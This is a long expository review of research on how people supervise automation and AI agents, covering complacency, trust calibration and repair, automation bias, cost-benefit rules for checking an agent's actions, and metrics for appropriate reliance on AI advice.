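*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do when an AI coding agent's work looks finished. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills were given six short programming tasks. In each task, the agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it, question the agent about it and run a set of automatic checks. The function had to pass these checks before the participant could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

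The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Visible defects made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Functions with silent defects passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. For instance, a billing function was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but ignored them. Anyone who tested a charge with an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total.

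Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

Most participants did more than the required checks, but much of their checking could not have exposed the defect. They reran the example they were given, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. The table shows how many attempts reached each of the usual steps to a fix.

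| Stage reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed one more silent defect in each round by other means. In five attempts across the two rounds, the screen showed evidence of the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it. In situation awareness terms, these participants perceived the evidence but didn't comprehend it.

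After people saw how their first three functions had performed, their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised defects more often. The improvement may be due to the feedback, practice, or both.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at four or five out of five. Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate. The time they spent was more informative than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects.

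They also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reading for idleness. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

A visible failure may have made people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. That would fit the flight experiments, in which steady success reduced monitoring. But the 9% comes from only six people, who faced a different mix of tasks. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty, yet three more fixes would have brought the 9% group close to the overall average. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result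 suggestive, which seems right.

The study had only six tasks, and a third of them had silent defects, so neither long watches nor rare defects can explain most of the misses. In the 500-action case, harmful actions are much rarer and the supervisor has about a minute for each action. But the study's participants did short exercises with no real consequences, and at least one said the low stakes had made them check less.

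### Telling complacency from sensible economy

That participant's explanation raises an objection to the idea of complacency. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that a person with several things to watch should look at a steady, reliable one only occasionally. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Researchers therefore can't infer complacency from a missed failure alone. They also have to know how often the person looked and how often they should have looked.

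The 1993 flight experiment measured how well people detected failures but did not compare their monitoring with an optimal pattern. Bagheri and Jamieson modeled such a pattern in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a similar simulation. In their model, the best pattern did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

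The idea that people were economising on attention also doesn't easily explain the results for the group whose routine caught only about 56% of malfunctions. Such a poor routine needed close watching, yet people monitored it worse than the changing routine, which caught more malfunctions on average. Moray was right about what counts as proof, but it is hard to see this group's use of attention as sensible.

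Researchers can also set a standard by deciding in advance what a proper check requires. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers knew which readings a person had to open to verify each diagnosis, and they measured complacency by the share left unopened. This let them detect complacency even when the aid was right. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more readings, but still not all the ones they needed to.

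*Looks Fine to Me* contains signs of both economy and complacency. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, some said they deliberately checked important work more closely, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Participants in the experiment had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. On average, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of five when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Their confidence hardly differed between the two cases. Someone who checks less thoroughly should be less sure of the result, unless they have good reason to trust the work. These participants had little reason to, because about half of the functions that passed the checks at the first attempt were wrong. They could not have known that in the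 first round, but they remained about as confident in the second.

The right amount of checking depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be and how much effort the check takes. A supervisor who skims the list of files the agent has read, but looks up the recipient of every message containing customer data, may be using their attention sensibly. One who has stopped opening the recipient log, yet is still certain that every message went to the right person, is probably complacent. An organisation could tell them apart by recording which log entries its supervisors open, before any message goes to the wrong person.

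## How trust in a machine forms and changes

A supervisor who stops checking the recipient log has usually come to trust the agent to address messages correctly. That trust may come from weeks of correct messages, from knowing how the agent looks up addresses, or only from its confident tone. Lee and See classify these sources of trust by what a person knows about the machine and by how the person turns that knowledge into trust.

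### What trust rests on

People can base their trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far. *Process* is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present task falls within that intention. A supervisor learns about the agent's performance by seeing it send 400 messages correctly, and about its process by finding out that it copies addresses from the customer database instead of guessing them from old messages.

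The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between people, starting with predictable behaviour and ending in faith. But in her later experiments with Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of the machine's purpose began with faith and judged its predictability later. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed stages and depends on what information people get first. New software usually comes with a statement of purpose but no track record, so early trust in it depends heavily on what its maker promises, and trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

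People form trust by analysis, analogy and feeling. Analysis means estimating from the evidence how likely a good result is. Analogy means judging the machine by its category, reputation or manners. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. Feeling is the reaction to a confirmed or violated expectation, and Lee and See think it affects people's analysis more than analysis affects it. A supervisor with a minute for each action has little time to analyse, so an accurate report of the agent's error rate may change their trust less than one alarming mistake does.

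### Right on average, wrong on every task

Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every task, as the table shows for the agent that takes 500 actions a day. The supervisor's expectations in the table are invented.

| Task | Actions a day | Harmful actions the supervisor expects | Harmful actions that occur | Trust is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | 300 | 3 | 0 | Too low |
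| Editing records | 100 | 2 | 1 | Too low |
| Sending messages | 100 | 0 | 4 | Too high |
| All tasks | 500 | 5 | 5 | Right |

This supervisor knows exactly how reliable the agent is overall. But if they check all the files and edits and let the messages through, they can catch at most one of the five harmful actions.

In Lee and See's terms, the supervisor's trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it does not match the abilities of the machine's separate parts and functions. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, if it reflects the machine's long-run record but misses short-term changes. For example, an agent may handle addresses well until someone imports a badly formatted customer list. For the rest of that day, a supervisor who trusts the agent as much as they did the day before trusts it too much.

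Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives a trust rating of five out of ten to a machine that fails half the time, and six to one that almost never fails, has poor resolution. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review, reports that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. This is a problem with very reliable systems. An agent that acts harmlessly 99.9% of the time acts harmfully a tenth as often as one at 99%, but a supervisor who samples a few dozen actions from each would probably find nothing wrong with either.

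### Trust in a simulated plant

In 1992 John Lee and Moray published an experiment that tracked how trust changed. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic, and rated their trust as the trials went on. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced faults that made a pump deliver more or less than its setting.

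Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is the output of the whole plant, operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible output. The fault term is 0 when the pump works and otherwise a code from 1 to 4, corresponding to average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35%.

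The first term gives trust inertia by carrying 57% of any rise or fall over to the next trial. The two "previous" terms, for fault and performance, remove part of what carried over. After a fault, 57% of the direct loss would remain on the next trial, but the previous-fault term restores 40% of that loss, leaving 17%. On each later trial, 57% of the remaining loss persists.

The table works through an example in which the plant normally runs at 80% of its best performance and a single fault of the largest size cuts this to 60% for one trial.

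| Trial | Predicted trust |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 |
| During the fault | 4.9 |
| One trial later | 8.2 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 |

Trust falls by almost half, regains most of the loss immediately and then recovers the rest slowly. If the fault persists, the equation predicts that trust will keep falling for several trials and settle at a lower level. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding events from two trials back did not improve the fit. Older events still affect current trust, but only through their effect on earlier trust.

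The equation has no ceiling, so steady perfect performance would take trust to 11.4 on a ten-point scale. It also predicts that trust will recover completely when the automation improves, but Lee and Moray found that it did not. Lee and See suggest that this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automation working. The performance term cannot account for this, since the plant may be running well because a person has taken over.

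In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators' use of automatic pump controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill. A model that combined trust, self-confidence, and each operator's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. Operators also monitored the controllers more often when they distrusted them.

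### Which errors cost the most trust

Failures generally lower trust more than successes raise it. A single linear equation models this poorly because in it a ten-point gain in performance raises trust by as much as a ten-point loss lowers it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) therefore proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

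*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes another approach, which represents trust as a Beta distribution. In a simple version, each success adds to one running total and each failure to another, and expected trust is the first total divided by the sum of both. Suppose both totals start at 2, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. A failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.29, while a failure after twenty successes lowers it only from 0.92 to 0.81. Early errors lower trust more because the person has seen little of the machine's performance.

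Lee and See report experiments in which people whose automation began with low reliability trusted and used it less, even after it improved. They also report that trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. But early reliability can lead people to expect perfection, and they may then abandon the machine at its first mistake. Some studies found that trust dropped steeply once reliability fell below a certain point, but their estimates of that point ranged from 60% to 90%.

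The visibility of an error can affect trust more than its consequences do. In Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* (1996), any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one, which operators could learn to work around. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed at tasks they found easy than when it failed at hard ones. By the same logic, an agent that misspells a customer's name may lose more trust than one that sends a well-written message to the wrong customer.

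Muir and Moray's results warrant some caution. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, the study's entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, from 2021, and classes it as failed. Unlike the original participants, those in the replication used automatic control more than manual control. People who have grown up with working computers may start from a different level of trust.

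### How far distrust spreads

In the plant experiments, distrust of one function of a faulty pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to independent equipment.

Later studies with other machines found that trust spread more. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could look at a photograph before accepting a label. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three were always right. Students with no information about accuracy trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Students who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback rated the faulty drone lower than the others, but their decisions improved little, and the faulty drone still lowered their performance with the good ones.

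Appearance may explain some of the difference, since a pump and a heater look more distinct than four identical drones. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) varied how distinct the components of a simulated smart home seemed. Their 82 participants used four automated components, one of which dropped from perfect reliability to 60%. Trust changed in every component when a single voice assistant spoke for all four, but fell only in the faulty one when each component had its own assistant.

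An AI agent resembles the single assistant because it sorts files and writes to customers in the same voice. A designer could give each function its own name, but people's trust might then become too specific to each function. The pumps were independent, whereas one AI model may do all of the agent's work. A misunderstanding that shows up in a message could therefore affect the agent's edits too. Whether distrust should spread to other functions depends on what caused the error.

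### Differences between people

Two people can trust the same machine differently. In a 2015 review of 101 papers, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust depends on the setting and the person's current state, including their workload. *Learned* trust comes from what the person has heard about the particular system beforehand and what they experience while using it.

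Disposition should matter most at the start, when people have little else to base their trust on. It can still have lasting effects, because trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. Lee and See think a small initial difference, enough to make one person switch the machine on and another continue by hand, may explain why people in the same experiment often end up differing widely.

A machine's characteristics seem to matter more for trust than those of the person using it. In a 2011 meta-analysis of research on trust in robots, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's characteristics, particularly its performance, were more strongly associated with trust than those of the person or the environment.

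### Correcting misplaced trust

A designer can try to correct a person's trust before the machine fails, after it fails, or whenever the person's behaviour suggests that they trust it too much or too little.

In 2019, Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University used a driving simulator to test how advance warning of a malfunction affects trust in an automated car. Forty-seven people took part, and for about half of them the car malfunctioned and pulled over safely. Some participants had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and had practised the emergency stop. The others knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale for those who experienced the malfunction.

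| Information beforehand | Before the malfunction | Just after | After more normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Detailed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The warning did not significantly lower initial trust, and it seems to have prevented most of the later drop. But the two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and Kraus and colleagues tested the drop within each group, not whether the drops differed between groups. The malfunction was also harmless, so steady trust afterward may be reasonable, but the study did not measure how much trust the car deserved.

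In 2020 Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed a theory that describes two ways to correct a person's trust in a machine. *Trust repair* raises trust that has fallen too far, for example through an apology or an explanation. *Trust dampening* lowers trust that has risen too high, for example by pointing out the machine's limits. Their paper was theoretical and did not measure the effects of either.

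*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* tested the effect of an apology after an artificial teammate gave one piece of bad advice in an online house search. Civilians' trust recovered more when the teammate apologised, but the military group showed no such effect. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that explaining why an aid might err led people to trust it and rely on it more, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it. An apology also doesn't make the next action safer. If an agent has sent customer data to the wrong address, its supervisor probably should trust it less until someone has fixed the cause.

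Telling people about a machine's limits, the obvious way to dampen trust, barely changed their initial trust in Kraus's experiment. The evidence for lowering trust is stronger for cues that appear only when someone seems to be over-trusting. Okamura and Yamada (2020) designed such cues in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* for people whose over-trust keeps them from seeing the machine's errors.

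One method infers trust from people's choices. A person who hands a task to the machine presumably expects it to do better than they would. The method therefore treats handing over a task the person would do better as over-trust, and keeping a task the machine would do better as under-trust.

In one experiment, people either inspected images of a road for potholes by eye or left the task to a drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while people inspecting by eye were right more than 80% of the time in both. The screen always showed the drone's current reliability. During the storm, the program gave a cue when someone chose the drone after choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

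| Cue | Inspections by eye, good weather | Inspections by eye, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Words | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, although they could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator fall. With the written cue, they did most of the inspections themselves. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the 12-point gain with the written cue is about what one would expect when that many inspections move from a method that is right 50% of the time to one that is right 86% of the time. The written cue also significantly improved people's ability to tell potholes from undamaged road.

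The results cover only the 116 of 194 people who got far enough within the time limit. Okamura and Yamada also measured choices rather than trust itself, so some people may have obeyed the cue without changing their opinion of the drone. In a second experiment, described in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada found that a simple cue helped 70 participants with under-trust as well.

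The method would be harder to use with an AI agent, because the program needs information about when the person would do better than the machine. The experimenters had this information because they controlled the drone's reliability. If software could identify which of the agent's 500 actions were harmful, it could block them without cueing the supervisor. Even if it couldn't, it might use a record showing that the agent makes most of its mistakes in messages, and prompt a supervisor who has approved twenty messages in a row without opening one.

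### Trust in AI agents at work

Outside the laboratory, researchers can observe what people allow an agent to do more easily than what people think of it. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, and also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets the greater use of automatic approval as a steady accumulation of trust, partly because the increase was gradual.

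Other explanations also fit. Some users may have needed time to find the setting that turns off approval requests. The most experienced users are also atypical. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and distrusted it would rarely use it that much.

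As users gained experience, they used automatic approval more but also interrupted more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. If experience had led to blind trust, interruptions should have fallen. Users who no longer approve each action have more occasions to interrupt, but that effect would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. If sessions had similar numbers of turns and only the share using automatic approval changed, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% otherwise. Experienced users probably also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they may have better instincts about when to step in, or may be attempting harder tasks.

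Rising trust can also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This pattern is consistent with calibrated trust, although Anthropic used its own model to judge success. On complex tasks, the agent also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Someone who has learned this can reasonably watch less closely if the agent asks at the right moments, but Anthropic has not established that it does.

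Among actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. If people trusted agents less on harder tasks, they should be more involved in the complex ones. Anthropic attributes the difference to the impracticality of approving every step when there are many. If so, people are relying on the agent because they lack time, not because they trust it. Programmers' habits may also be a poor guide for someone whose agent writes to customers, because programmers can test code before using it and that supervisor usually has no such test.

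Later figures will be harder to interpret because many people will give the agent more freedom without having decided to trust it more. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on several plans now start in a mode that lets the agent stop less often for approval.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers mostly measure people's trust in a machine with questionnaires. Kraus and colleagues shortened a widely used one that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Jian and colleagues collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, grouped them statistically and turned the groups into statements to agree or disagree with. Other questionnaires start from theory. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), for example, builds on Lee and See's performance, process and purpose.

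Researchers disagree about whether trust scales should measure distrust separately. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, but Joseph Lyons and colleagues later found signs that they are separate and that a person could score high on both. For example, a supervisor might well trust an agent's competence and still suspect that it will do something strange.

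Questionnaire answers often predict behaviour badly. In Shaw's experiment, people who knew the drones' accuracy rated them more appropriately but used them little better. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, the reverse of what the scale should predict. In another study they cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help.

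A questionnaire cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because a supervisor who over-trusts an agent would sincerely report that the trust is warranted. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asks users whether their trust matched the system's performance, but acknowledges that a direct test would need independent evidence of that performance.

In Lee's plant experiments, people's ratings closely tracked their behaviour. Lee repeatedly asked them about the automation they were using at the time and about their confidence in doing the job by hand. An organisation could ask its supervisors similarly specific questions, such as how many of an agent's next hundred messages will go to the wrong person and how many of its next hundred file changes will be wrong, and then compare their estimates with the actual counts. This would identify supervisors whose estimates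 are right on average but wrong for each task, which a general rating of trust would miss.

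## When relying on the machine is the right choice

A supervisor may know that 4% of an agent's messages go to the wrong person and still not know which ones to check. With calibrated trust, the supervisor knows only how likely an error is. The decision to rely on the agent also depends on how much harm an error would do, how long a check takes and how likely the check is to find an error.

How much people trust an AI system is often a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they would rely on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still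 followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance fell less than trust.

A gap between trust and reliance can be sensible, since a person may follow advice they distrust because they have nothing better to go on. Telling a sensible choice from a mistake requires a standard for when relying on the machine is right.

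### When a check is worth making

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cost *L*. A check costs *c* and catches a harmful action with probability *d*. Without the check, the average loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the supervisor pays *c* and still suffers the harm that the check misses, for an average of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second figure is smaller when

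*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the chance that the check would catch it, exceeds the cost of checking.

For the agent that takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful, *p* is 1%. Suppose each harmful action takes 400 minutes to repair and each check takes one minute. An unchecked action then requires four minutes of repair on average.

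| Harmful actions the check catches | Average repair time saved per check | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 minutes | 1 minute | 2.2 minutes gained |
| 25% | 1 minute | 1 minute | Break-even |
| 10% | 0.4 minutes | 1 minute | 0.6 minutes lost |

A supervisor who catches only 10% of harmful actions would do better to let the agent run, even though the agent is no safer than before. Glancing at every request wastes the supervisor's time if it catches almost nothing, although it may look more responsible than ignoring them all.

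Under this rule, whether to check the agent's work depends on the task. In the earlier breakdown, four of the five harmful actions were among 100 messages, one was among 100 edits to records, and none were among 300 file-sorting actions. The break-even catch rate is about 6% for messages and 25% for edits. At a catch rate of 80%, checking all 500 actions would stop four of the five harmful ones but take 500 minutes, more than an eight-hour day. Checking only the messages and edits would stop the same number in 200 minutes, so relying on the agent is the right choice for file sorting.

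The simple rule leaves out harmless actions that the supervisor stops by mistake. If the supervisor wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions and each mistake wastes ten minutes, a check takes about half a minute longer on average, and the break-even catch rate rises from 25% to about 37%. The rule also leaves out what the supervisor learns by checking. A supervisor who never opens a sorted file will not find out when the agent starts sorting badly, so it makes sense to keep checking a few files at random.

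The calculation also has to include losses to everyone affected, including the supervisor. If a misdirected message mainly hurts the customer, while checking takes the supervisor's time, a supervisor who acts sensibly in their own interest may still check too little by this standard.

People seem to respond to these quantities, at least roughly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking against its likely benefit. They are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

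### Self-confidence, workload and accountability

The rule depends on whether a check would improve on the machine, so the supervisor's own ability matters as much as the machine's. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators of the simulated pasteurization plant tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over otherwise.

People can misjudge either side of this comparison. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on an AI system. The same mistake can distort the checking rule. A supervisor who expects to catch 80% of harmful actions but actually catches 10% will keep spending a minute on checks that save 24 seconds.

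A supervisor with nothing else to do can spend a minute checking an action without neglecting anything else. When forty other requests are waiting, spending that minute on one action leaves less time to check the others. A busy supervisor should therefore check fewer actions and choose them more carefully. The flight-simulation experiments on complacency suggest that busy people are better at reducing the number of checks than at choosing which actions to check.

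Holding supervisors accountable can make them bear more of the loss. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. When Mosier and her colleagues studied professional pilots, externally imposed accountability made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for everything they do in the cockpit, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. An office worker approving an agent's requests may respond to accountability more like the students did.

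### Automation bias

Mosier and Skitka's experiments made "automation bias" a standard term for relying on a system's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence is available.

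In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulated aircraft and watch a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events on the gauges and recommended responses. The aid was usually but not always right. The gauges were always correct, and the researchers told the students so.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students watching the same gauges without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. These figures show that people who had an aid stopped using evidence that was in front of them. They don't show whether people are better off without an aid, because they cover only the events on which it failed.

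Professional pilots made the same errors in a more realistic simulator. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it running normally. Pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards, most remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

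Under the checking rule, the high stakes gave the pilots a reason to look at the other instruments, which would have taken seconds. That reason holds even though ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing one good engine.

The two errors seem to have different causes. The accountability experiment traced omission errors to lapses of vigilance. Commission errors came partly from failing to consider other information and partly from believing that the aid's judgement was better.

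An AI agent can invite both omission and commission errors. If it requests approval only for actions it classes as consequential, its supervisor may take the absence of a request as a sign that nothing consequential is happening. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve kinds of over-reliance, including the assumption that an agent will ask for human help when it needs it. The list is a proposal without data, but Skitka and her colleagues measured the same mechanism. A supervisor can guard against omission errors by inspecting some actions that the agent did not flag. That does little about commission errors, where the supervisor is looking at the right action but reads the agent's summary of a message instead of the message itself.

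### The cost of overriding a better system

On the night of 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the two crews complementary instructions. The instructions were for the cargo crew to descend and the airliner's crew to climb. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late and could not see these instructions, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

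The crew had good reason to follow the controller's direct order. Keeping aircraft apart was the controller's job, and the rules at the time were unclear about whether the order or the machine's instruction took priority. But the machine had better information than the controller, and climbing as it instructed would probably have saved everyone.

Less dramatic overrides can add up to harm. In 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported on 15 firms that had begun to test job applicants by computer. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of the overrides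 were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so banning all overrides would have prevented their improvements.

These studies judge overrides by outcomes that the researchers could count, such as how long a worker stayed, and a manager may want more from a worker than that. Experiments with known answers avoid this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they could have been right on at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

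A supervisor who repeatedly stops harmless actions causes losses that are harder to see than a message sent to the wrong customer. When an invoice goes out a day late because someone doubted a correct address, nobody files an incident report. Researchers have also paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and only eight reported a measure of under-reliance.

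### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with a machine cannot separate these errors, because a person may agree with correct advice that they did not need. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of the two is right, and compute two rates:

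- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer.

Both would be 100% for someone who always recognised which answer was right.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict, without an explanation, switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. The two rates have to be read together, because these people followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice, but someone who ignored the content of the advice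 and switched at random in 29% of cases would have scored about the same.

These people also had little reason to switch. The AI was normally about 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and people working alone were right on about 55%. A low rate of switching to correct advice does not show that someone would have done better by switching more.

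Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

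An invented example shows how both approaches work. A supervisor decides which of two customers a message is for, and then an agent does the same. They disagree 100 times. The only clue to who is likely to be right is that the supervisor has dealt with some of the customers personally.

| Customer | Disagreements | Agent right | Supervisor switches to the right answer | Supervisor right at first | Supervisor keeps the right answer |
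|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Familiar | 40 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 15 |

Relative AI reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%, while relative self-reliance is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, so the supervisor looks too willing to follow the agent.

The second approach compares the supervisor's result with what was achievable. Following the agent on unfamiliar customers and overruling it on familiar ones would have given 80 right answers. Following it every time would have given 60, so good judgement could have added 20. The supervisor got 45 + 15 = 60 right answers and so gained nothing from judging case by case.

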